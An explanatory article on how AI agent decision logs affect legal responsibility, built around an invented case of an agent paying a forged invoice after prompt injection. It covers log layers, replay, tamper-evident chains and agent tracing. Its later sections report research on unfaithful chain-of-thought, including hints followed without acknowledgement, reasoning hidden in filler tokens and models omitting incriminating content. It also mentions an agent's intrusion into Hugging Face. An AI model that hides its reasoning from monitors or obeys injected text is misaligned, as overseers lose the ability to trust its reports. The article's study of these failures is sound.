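# How Complete Decision Logs Change Who Is Held Responsible for What an AI Agent Does

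## How responsibility for an AI agent's act is assigned

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, sending emails or making payments, with little human direction. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to book a holiday. The agent splits the job into steps, picks a hotel, pays for the flights and downloads the boarding passes.

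Many agents leave a decision log, a detailed record of a run from its inputs to its last action. The log may include a reasoning trace, which is the text that the underlying model writes while working towards an answer or action. Investigators of an employee's costly mistake have to piece together what the employee had read and thought from memory and circumstance, but if an agent made the mistake, much of that material may already be in the log. Opinions differ on whether such a log makes it easier or harder to hold somebody responsible.

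Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, because AI systems have no legal personality. The Law Commission concludes that a claimant has to find a person or company to answer for what the system did. Lawyers call cases where there is no such person or company "liability gaps". Companies have occasionally tried to create such a gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

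English law does not treat an AI agent as a kind of employee either. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the legal position on non-deliberate harms for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. An employer is vicariously liable, meaning liable without personal fault, for wrongs that its staff commit. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce holds that this rule applies only when a legal person committed the wrong, and an AI is not a legal person. A claimant therefore has to look at what the people around the agent did.

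### The parties

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the model or the agent product. Several companies may share this work. One may collect the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it to a task and a fourth sell it as part of a software product. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats them all as one developer because the same principles would decide each company's share of liability. However, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker) reports the taskforce's view that a company that builds a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable in negligence, while the maker of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses it could not foresee.

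The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions: which accounts it can reach, how much it can spend, and whether a human has to approve its actions. The user gives the agent its tasks. Inside a company, the user is normally an employee of the deployer, while a private person with a shopping agent is both deployer and user. An outside attacker has no permissions and tries to manipulate the agent through what it reads, for example by hiding instructions in an email. This is called prompt injection. The victim may be the deployer or someone with no connection to any of these parties.

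### The payment case

In the payment case, which is invented and not tied to any particular country's law, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads an email with an attached invoice that a fraudster has forged to show a new bank account. It pays 40,000 euros into that account, and the money disappears.

The log shows the email, then a line in the reasoning trace noting that the bank details differ from those on file, and then the payment. It also shows that the company, as deployer, had switched off human approval. It includes records of three similar near-misses from earlier weeks, which nobody had read.

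The case is plausible. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the London security think tank, describes a very small business whose agent settles invoices under £1,000 and sends money to a fraudster's account after following text hidden in one of them. Under British rules, a bank has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. But customers can consent in advance, and the business did give its agent authority to pay. A separate scheme refunds customers whom a fraudster has tricked into paying, but its wording refers to deceiving a consumer, and it is unclear how that applies when the fraudster deceived only software. The commentary also distinguishes permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details from the much broader permission to choose who receives the money, which matters for the payment case as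 well.

What the company in the payment case consented to depends on the permissions it gave and on how a court reads them. A good record does not settle this by itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, records the information presented to each participant in a disputed transaction. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records don't help when an agent buys something its owner did not approve.

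### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about who is responsible for the loss of the 40,000 euros may mean different things by "responsible". In one sense, the fraudster, the agent and whoever switched off approval are all responsible because they all helped cause the loss. This sense implies no blame, as when a storm is responsible for a fallen tree.

A person must meet further conditions to deserve blame. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) identifies a core idea in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that we are responsible for our actions provided we can understand the considerations that bear on them and can direct our own behaviour. The fraudster meets both conditions. Whether the manager who switched off approval deserves blame depends largely on what the manager knew or should have found out, and on whether there is an excuse, meaning a reason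 not to blame someone for a wrongful act.

An agent can cause harm without deserving any blame, and Du and Chen (2026) show in *Audita* how an attacker could exploit this. They design an audit system for fleets of AI-controlled machines. A malicious program could issue a harmful command only when it sees a harmless message from another agent. The harm would not have happened without that message, so its sender is a cause, even though it followed every rule. The system therefore reports causal involvement separately from culpability, and finds a party culpable only if that party also breached a duty of its own.

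A party can owe compensation without deserving blame. A hospital, for example, has a duty to treat its patients safely and cannot pass that duty on to others. According to Mishcon de Reya, if an AI tool injures a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. Conversely, the fraudster in the payment case deserves most of the blame but will probably never pay any compensation.

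A log helps most directly with the duty to give an account, which means explaining what happened and answering questions about it. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), accountability depends on being able to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted, including the data, model versions and approvals involved. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a visible record can become a substitute for responsibility if no forum can question the organisation that produced it. The company in the payment case, for example, could publish its whole log and still never explain why nobody read the near-misses.

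### What a claimant has to show

Most court cases about harm from an AI agent will concern compensation. The requirements vary by country and type of claim, but a claimant usually has to prove an act, either fault or a defect, causation, and damage. According to Herbosch, a claimant in negligence must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. In product liability, the claimant must instead show that a product was defective when the developer sold it and that the defect caused the damage.

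| The claimant shows | The defendant can answer | Where the log in the payment case bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| An act, or a failure to act where there was a duty | "Someone else did it" or "we had no duty towards you" | It fixes the payment and the approval setting, but not whether a legal duty existed |
| Fault, or a defect in the product | "We took reasonable care" or "no such product is free of errors" | Approval was off, the near-misses went unread, and the agent paid despite the mismatch |
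| Causation | "It would have happened anyway", "the fraudster broke the chain" or "nobody could have foreseen it" | It gives the order of events and a starting point for testing what approval would have changed |
| Damage | "The law does not compensate this loss" or "you were partly at fault" | It gives the amount and the receiving account, and the claimant's own conduct |

To prove causation, the claimant must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. English courts sometimes relax this where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. Herbosch notes that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise event, which weakens the common defence that AI is unpredictable. The Law Commission makes the same point with a household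 robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Such an injury, however unlikely, is a foreseeable risk of putting a robot in a home, though a maker that took every reasonable precaution may still not have breached a duty. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions mean a deployer ought already to know of this kind of harm. In the payment case, foreseeability barely depends on those incidents because the company had three warnings in its own files.

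According to Whittaker's summary of the English position, a company that builds or deploys an AI will probably not be liable when a wrongdoer misuses it, unless the danger was obvious. The company will probably be liable when the AI causes harm by acting on its own, if the harm was foreseeable. The fraudulent payment fits both descriptions. The developer's lawyer would start with the forged email, while the company's lawyer would start with the line about the bank details, because the agent went on to pay anyway.

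Some legal claims and most crimes require a particular state of mind, such as knowledge, and the Law Commission stresses that the person held responsible must have had it, not the AI system. A sentence in a reasoning trace that no human read therefore does not prove that anybody at the company knew about the changed account.

The company lost its own money, so it would be the claimant and the developer would be the obvious defendant. Negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely financial loss and product liability consistently does, so the contract between the two would probably matter more than either. The log would be evidence against the company as well as for it. Where the law reduces damages for a claimant's own fault, a finding that the company was 60 per cent to blame would cut its damages from 40,000 euros to 16,000. Some American states award nothing once the claimant's share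 of the blame reaches half, a rule that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, call a liability "cliff". If the money had belonged to a client, the company would be a defendant, and the disabled approval and unread warnings would be the client's best evidence.

### Two expectations about complete logs

Some people expect a complete explanation of an agent's act to remove blame or shift it to the machine. When people hear only that a company paid a fraudster 40,000 euros, they ask who was so careless. A log breaks that event into a long sequence of steps, each following from the one before, and every human contribution begins to look small and distant. The agent was also the last to act before the money left. Lawyers have argued for years about a similar problem with brain scans in criminal trials, where the worry is that jurors who see the mechanism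 behind an act will stop seeing a person who could have done otherwise.

Some evidence suggests that people blame the AI system when given the option. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. One of these jurors assigned 65 per cent of the fault to an AI that had deleted business data and put no separate blame on the company behind it, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

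The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started from the same split in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved all 15 points to the deployer. Another scaled up the three human shares in proportion. The third raised the victim to 25 and the user to 45, and lowered the deployer to 30. In 73 per cent of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. In 27 per cent, the deployer took on less than it would have under proportional scaling, which is a more lenient test. The jurors read short descriptions rather than logs, so the experiment shows where people move an AI's share of the blame when the law doesn't allow it to be blamed, but not whether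 reading a log would lead them to blame the AI more in the first place.

Others expect complete records to fix blame on identifiable people. The company in the payment case can say that its software malfunctioned if there is no log, but a complete log would force it to explain a setting that somebody changed and three warnings that nobody read. Engineers often design logs for this purpose. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes "decision journals" that keep human approvals and overrides next to the agent's inputs, reasoning traces and actions, so that an organisation can assign responsibility among the people and AI systems involved. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), even permitted actions need a trace, and ordinary monitoring tools do not address how to attribute responsibility.

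Du and Chen take this expectation furthest. They observe that after an accident in an automated factory, the machine vendor, the algorithm provider, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all have reason to blame one another. They propose a tamper-evident record of every command, from which a program works out a verdict on duty, breach, causation and harm. The verdict is meant to inform legal judgment, not replace it. The method rests on strong assumptions, including that all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel. It can also find a party culpable only for breaching a duty that somebody registered beforehand. If no one at the company had the job of reading near-misses, the system would have no breach to report, although a court might well decide that someone should have had that job.

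A log may both give a court better evidence against the deployer and make jurors more inclined to blame the agent. Blaming the agent more doesn't necessarily mean blaming people less. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the leading cause. Adding a developer to the story hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the human user. If the same pattern holds for logs, entries that expose a developer's mistake might reduce blame on the deployer's manager more than blame on the agent.

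In the same experiments, participants judged a developer that had ignored its safety tests for profit about as harshly as one that had never run any. Showing who knew what, as logs do, may therefore affect blame less than some people expect. If people treat the company in the payment case the same way, they may blame it about equally whether its staff read the three near-misses and carried on or never opened the file.

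## What a decision log records and what it leaves out

A real run produces far more records than the payment case, and normally no single organisation keeps them all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national cyber agencies, lists the parts of an agent: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. All of these can leave records, which fall into six layers.

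| Layer | Question it answers | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and tool calls | What did the agent do, and when? | The deployer, and outside services such as the bank |
| Inputs and retrieved documents | What information did the agent have? | The deployer, and the company hosting the model for whatever text reached the model |
| Reasoning trace | What did the model write on the way to the action? | The company hosting the model, which may pass on only a summary |
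| Configuration, permissions and human approvals | What could the agent do, and who gave it permission? | The deployer |
| Model version and random seeds | Which model ran, and could it run the same way again? | The company hosting the model |
| Internal activations | What did the model compute at each step? | Usually nobody |

The company hosting the model is often its developer. A deployer that runs a model on its own machines can keep every layer itself.

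### From actions to approvals

Actions are the simplest layer. For each tool call, the log can record the tool's name, the inputs, the result and the time. In the payment case, the bank's records would independently confirm the transfer. Agent software often logs only the events its designers thought worth logging, so *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source "black-box recorder" that captures what the agent actually sends to models and tools. By default, the agent keeps working if the recorder fails, which protects the deployer's business but can leave a gap in the log.

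Inputs are harder to record properly, because the model receives only the text that the agent software assembles for each call. A link to a web page is a poor substitute, since the page may change. On long runs the software also replaces older text with a summary to save space, which engineers call compaction. An instruction such as "phone the supplier before accepting new bank details" could be left out of the summary, and the agent would then break a rule that was no longer in its input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes writing a log entry whenever the software compacts text, merges memories or rolls back to an earlier state. Checking whether a summary kept every rule takes another model call, and the paper leaves open how much this would cost and how many real failures it would catch.

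The reasoning trace is the easiest layer for a human to read, but it may not contain the real reason for an action.

The log in the payment case doesn't show who switched off human approval, or why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes giving such decisions their own log entries. The proposed audit trail covers a model's whole life, from training to incident response, and records technical events in the same sequence as approvals, waivers of standard controls, and attestations (for example, that an evaluation is complete). The entry for each decision records who made it, the reason, the scope and any conditions. A waiver in the payment case might have named the finance director, given a backlog as the reason, and covered invoices under 5,000 euros until the end of March. Anyone reading it would see that the director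 had not agreed to waive approval for the 40,000-euro payment.

Few organisations keep such entries in one place. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators might have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads to find out which version was running and who had approved it.

Some omissions are deliberate. A recording copies prompts and tool arguments, which may contain passwords or personal data, so the testing tool in *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before saving. In the payment case, a filter that blanked out account numbers would protect suppliers' privacy but prevent anyone from comparing the forged number with the one on file. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access controls.

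How a log is organised also affects how much evidence an auditor can find in it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test with records from 44 runs of AI agents that develop financial strategies. An AI auditor had to find particular pieces of evidence, with the same number of lookups each time. When the records linked the files by stage of work, the auditor found all the evidence and the researchers could replay the decisions in all 44 runs. With the same files but without the links, the auditor found 43.2 per cent of the evidence, and the researchers could not replay any of the runs. With only the final files, the auditor found 27.6 per cent.

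### Storing activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Any attempt to explain an action by what happened inside the model depends on them, but they take up a lot of storage space.

Consider a model with 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes per number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

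A long agent run might involve 100,000 tokens. Its layer outputs would take up about 131 GB, and the calculations within each layer would add more. The text, at around four characters per token, would take up about 0.4 MB.

A deployer with a thousand such runs a day would produce 131 terabytes of layer outputs daily. Developers do store data on this scale for research. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, roughly the layer outputs of 840,000 such runs, to produce tools for studying the insides of its Gemma 3 models. But storing this much would be an extraordinary expense for a company using an agent to pay invoices.

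Replay offers a cheaper route. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a model first computes a probability for every possible next token, and that a separate procedure then picks one with the help of a random number generator. In simplified form:

output = D(P, R)

Here P stands for the probabilities, which depend on the model and the text it has received; R is the state of the random number generator; and D is the picking procedure. Together with the hardware and software that do the arithmetic, these determine both the output and the activations, so an investigator could recompute the activations when needed.

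This requires a saved copy of the model. A model of the size above has about 70 billion parameters, which take up roughly 140 GB at two bytes each. That is about as much space as the activations from a single long run, and one copy works for every run of that version.

Investigators who only want the activations can feed the model the recorded text instead of having it generate its answer again. This avoids random sampling and gives small rounding differences little opportunity to build up. Having the model generate a new answer, to see whether it would make the payment again, is much more sensitive to both.

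### Why a replay can go differently

A seed is the number that sets the starting point of a random number generator. Reusing the seed repeats the random choices, but several other things can still change the result.

Other users' traffic can change a model's answer. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why batch size matters. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A different batch size can change the order of additions inside the model, which slightly changes the score of each possible token. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher.

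The lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the highest-scoring token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". All 1,000 answers matched when the lab used new code that kept the order of additions the same for every batch size. The new code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload with a smaller model, even after some optimisation.

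The difference is trivial in a biography, but when an agent is nearly undecided between paying a 40,000-euro invoice and querying it, the same effect could determine whether it pays.

Anyone who controls the machines can replay a run exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two separate computers with the same type of chip. It also reports tiny differences in the scores between two types of chip, so a replay may need the original type of hardware as well as the original model.

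Customers of a hosted model have no such control. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may silently put a new version behind the same model name. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help users notice such changes, but the fingerprint doesn't restore the old version. If the developer in the payment case has deleted the version that made the payment, nobody can replay the decision exactly.

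An investigator may also doubt that the version named in the log wrote the recorded text. *DiFR* (2025) offers two ways to check. One uses the tokens and the seed, and reliably detects a wrongly configured model with 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The other uses activations and does not need the seed. It can detect a small deviation using a single token, but it requires saved data about the activations.

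A seed also cannot stop a web page or database entry from changing, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. The usual remedy is to record every response and play it back. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each request in the log and returns the recorded answer without calling the model again. A strict mode also catches components that depend on something outside the log, such as the current time. Replay reliably reconstructs what happened, but it cannot show whether the model would make the same choice again, because the model does not run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise treats rerunning a hosted model as a new experiment rather than a reproduction.

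Recorded responses also cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of responses is insufficient if the agent makes different requests, and that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for requests with no recorded answer. If the payment agent looked up the supplier's phone number only during a replay, for example, the log would contain no result for that search. Whoever ran the replay would have to supply one, and the two sides in a lawsuit might well disagree about what it should be.

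### Detecting changes to a log

The company in the payment case controls its own log and has an obvious motive to delete the line about the bank details. A hash chain makes such a deletion detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. In the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues built, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous fingerprint.

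The payment might produce the following chain. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email arrives with an invoice and a new account number | GENESIS | 4f1a |
| 2 | Reasoning trace notes that the bank details differ | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Agent pays 40,000 euros | 9c07 | e25b |

Suppose a manager deletes the remark in entry 2. That entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 71d8, but entry 3 still contains the old one, 9c07. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

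A more careful manager could recalculate entries 2 and 3 as well, so that the chain matches again. Cutting entries off the end would also leave no mismatch. The company can make both changes detectable by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. If the outsider holds e25b and the company's log now ends in something else, somebody has changed the log. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest cryptographic signatures, which show who wrote an entry.

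None of this makes an entry true. If the software wrote down the wrong account number, the chain preserves the wrong number. An intact record may also come from an unknown source, so Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software reports separately whether a record is unchanged and how far anyone can trust the signer's identity.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Everyone in the payment case knows whose agent made the payment. But the fraudster may also have used an agent, to write the emails, and the company would not know whose it was. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe how the evidence is divided in such cases. The victim sees the harmful messages but not the account that produced them. The company hosting the model has logs that link every model call to an account, but it can't see what the agent did in the outside world. When an OpenAI agent broke into the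 AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, for example, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, but the connection to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

Chocron and colleagues propose a tracing protocol in which an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a marker in something the agent will read. The body notes the time and asks the hosting companies to search their logs from a short period around then for the marker. Each company searches its own logs, so the body never sees unrelated customers' conversations. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts.

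The simplest marker is a unique string, such as a made-up reference code in a reply to the fraudster. In the experiments, the researchers recovered every code they put into a conversation. Codes on web pages sometimes did not reach the model, because agents often strip or summarise a page first.

An operator trying to avoid detection could rewrite all incoming text to remove such codes. In that case, the protocol uses a combination of ordinary characteristics, such as a message's topic and tone. The authority secretly picks, say, five from a longer list and works them into the text. The hosting company then looks for sessions that contain at least three or four of them.

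| Setting | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

These rates apply when nobody tries to evade the search. Deliberate rewriting lowered them, by a great deal in conversations, but it also tended to damage the information the agent needed for its task.

Even a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 false matches alongside the correct one if 10,000 conversations were active in the search window. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also finds fewer of the true ones. For web pages, requiring all five characteristics reduced false matches to 2.0 per cent and the share of marked pages found to 86.3 per cent. Chocron and colleagues therefore present the output as a list of candidates for review. The conversations in their tests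 were synthetic, so the rates on a real company's logs could differ.

The protocol also traces an agent only to an account, and linking that account to a person takes further investigation. It cannot trace agents that run on the operator's own hardware, because no hosting company has a log to search.

### What guidance asks for

Under international guidance published in July 2026, which drew on the practices of leading AI companies, agent developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Users should also be able to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers are responsible for protecting logs against tampering and setting up monitoring and alerts. In the payment case, an alert could have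 shown someone the three near-misses before the fraudster's email arrived. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them has to keep the records consistent.

Rejected plans could be valuable evidence. If the trace contained "I could ask the accounts team to confirm, but the invoice is due today", the company could argue that the developer's model had identified the safe course and rejected it. But a log can contain only the rejected plans that the model wrote down. In its security guidance, Google is more cautious and asks for intermediate reasoning steps where feasible.

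The influence of retrieved information is even harder to log. Software can record that the forged invoice reached the model, and the model may write that it relied on the invoice. Neither entry measures how much the invoice affected the decision. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their proposal, which can show the order of events but not whether one event caused another.

### What "complete" can mean

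A log can be called complete if it records every input, model output, tool call, setting and approval in a run, in order, and is protected against later changes. If it also records the exact model version and the responses of outside services, it may be possible to replay the run. Even a log that meets this demanding standard would lack much of what a court might want to know.

The model's tendency to pay despite a mismatch came from its training, which ended before the run began. Ojewale and colleagues want developers to keep records of that stage too, including the sources of the training data, how the developer filtered it, the training settings and the evaluations that justified release. A developer that won't share these records could publish signed references that let outsiders check that the records exist and have not changed. Even full access would show only what went into the model,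 not which examples led it to pay.

The company's deliberations also happen outside the log. A waiver may give the finance director's reason for switching off approval, but an objection a colleague raised beforehand will be in an email, meeting minutes or only someone's memory. There may be no document explaining why the near-misses went unread, because people rarely record their reasons for something they never decided to do.

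The log also has no entry for options the agent never considered. What a missing entry proves depends on whether it is missing from the tool calls or the reasoning trace. If the log contains every tool call and none is a phone call to the supplier, the agent did not phone the supplier through any of its tools. If the reasoning trace never mentions phoning the supplier, the agent may not have thought of it, or may have considered it without writing it down.

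## Whether the recorded reasoning is the real reason

A language model can write a sentence about its task that has little or no influence on what it does next. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a reasoning trace states what actually produced the action. A lawyer reading the log in the payment case would probably treat the line about the bank details as testimony that the agent noticed the mismatch and paid anyway, even though the line may have had little or no influence on the payment.

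An investigator may have two sources besides the trace, which the model writes before it acts. Anyone can ask the agent afterwards why it paid, and it will write a new explanation. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they set up cases in which they know one of them. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models that write long reasoning traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where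 it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites those figures and extends the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. All six hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

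Five of the hints added text to the question, and these changed 10,276 answers. The sixth only reordered the options and rarely had any effect. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 7,161 of the traces behind these changed answers, or 69.7 per cent, relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

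| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search backed by three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data fields contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
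| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two right-hand columns describe the same traces. The keyword search passed any trace that used a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 looked for signs that the professor's opinion was a reason for the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledging them and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

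A keyword search would find the mismatch in the line from the payment case, but the line doesn't show whether or how the mismatch affected the decision.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A rougher keyword count found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A company that saves only the messages its agent sends to staff would lose most of these acknowledgements.

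### Hints that arrive by email

Young put the hints in the question itself, whereas an agent that pays invoices gets most of its information through tools, such as an email search. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, tested whether this matters. They gave 15 models questions on which people take sides, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, together with information about the user's own leanings. Sometimes the information was in the user's message, and sometimes a tool returned the identical text. The researchers then counted how many answers followed the user's leanings, and how many of the traces behind those answers stated a decision to do so. The two figures give the share of answers with unacknowledged influence:

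unacknowledged share = share that followed × (1 − share of those that stated the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's leanings and this influence appears in 60 per cent of those answers' traces, it is missing from the traces of 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the user's leanings from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unacknowledged influence from the user's message increased.

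Gema and colleagues also had a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score transcripts for signs that the answer followed the user's leanings. It ranked an influenced transcript above an uninfluenced one 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving it the reasoning trace as well as the answer improved its rankings slightly when the information was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the information came from a tool.

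These experiments were about opinions rather than payments, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves. But the forged invoice in the payment case also arrived by email, so if the trace never mentions the email's urgent tone, that is only weak evidence that the tone had no effect.

### What an omission proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint tests count traces as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A model computes many things in parallel, and a short text can report only some of them. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each trace that had failed a hint test with three dots. If the answer then changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer even though it left out the hint. With the professor hint, the answer changed for roughly 20 to 40 per cent of one small model's traces, but usually for less than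 20 per cent of the other two models' traces.

The models also wrote many traces for the same question. With one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. Extra traces made little difference when the hint was in data fields or in marks beside the answers, so incompleteness can explain only some of the omissions. The published version, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), adds models trained for reasoning and concludes only that leaving out the hint words does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful.

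A hint can also affect a model's decision by shaping the trace, even if the trace never mentions it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that such traces are often not purely after-the-fact rationalisations. In the payment case, a threatening email might lead the model to write that the supplier has always been reliable and that late payment would harm the relationship. Both statements could be true and could contribute to the decision to pay, even though the trace omits the threat that prompted them.

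How reliable a trace is also depends on the difficulty of the task. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models followed simple hints without saying so, though the extent varied widely between them. They seldom followed hints that they first had to decode, and when they did, the trace showed the decoding. Such results support the argument in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that traces may contain enough information for monitoring, even though readers should not take everything in them at face value. But deciding whether to pay an invoice takes very little reasoning, so traces of that decision are probably less dependable.

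Some models can also do useful work without recording it in readable text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent. Newer models don't always reveal more in their written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

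### Asking the agent afterwards

Suppose the company asks its agent the next morning why it paid the forged invoice. The software sends the model the log or a summary of it, and the model, which has no other memory of the payment, writes an answer. If the same version of the model reads the same text, it will compute much the same activations again, but it may not be able to report them accurately.

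Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined the evidence that models can introspect. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers had inserted a concept into Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues pointed out that Claude might have noticed only that something was unusual. They repeated the test on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models frequently reported that someone had tampered with their activations in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. The researchers conclude that current evidence does not establish that models monitor their own internal states.

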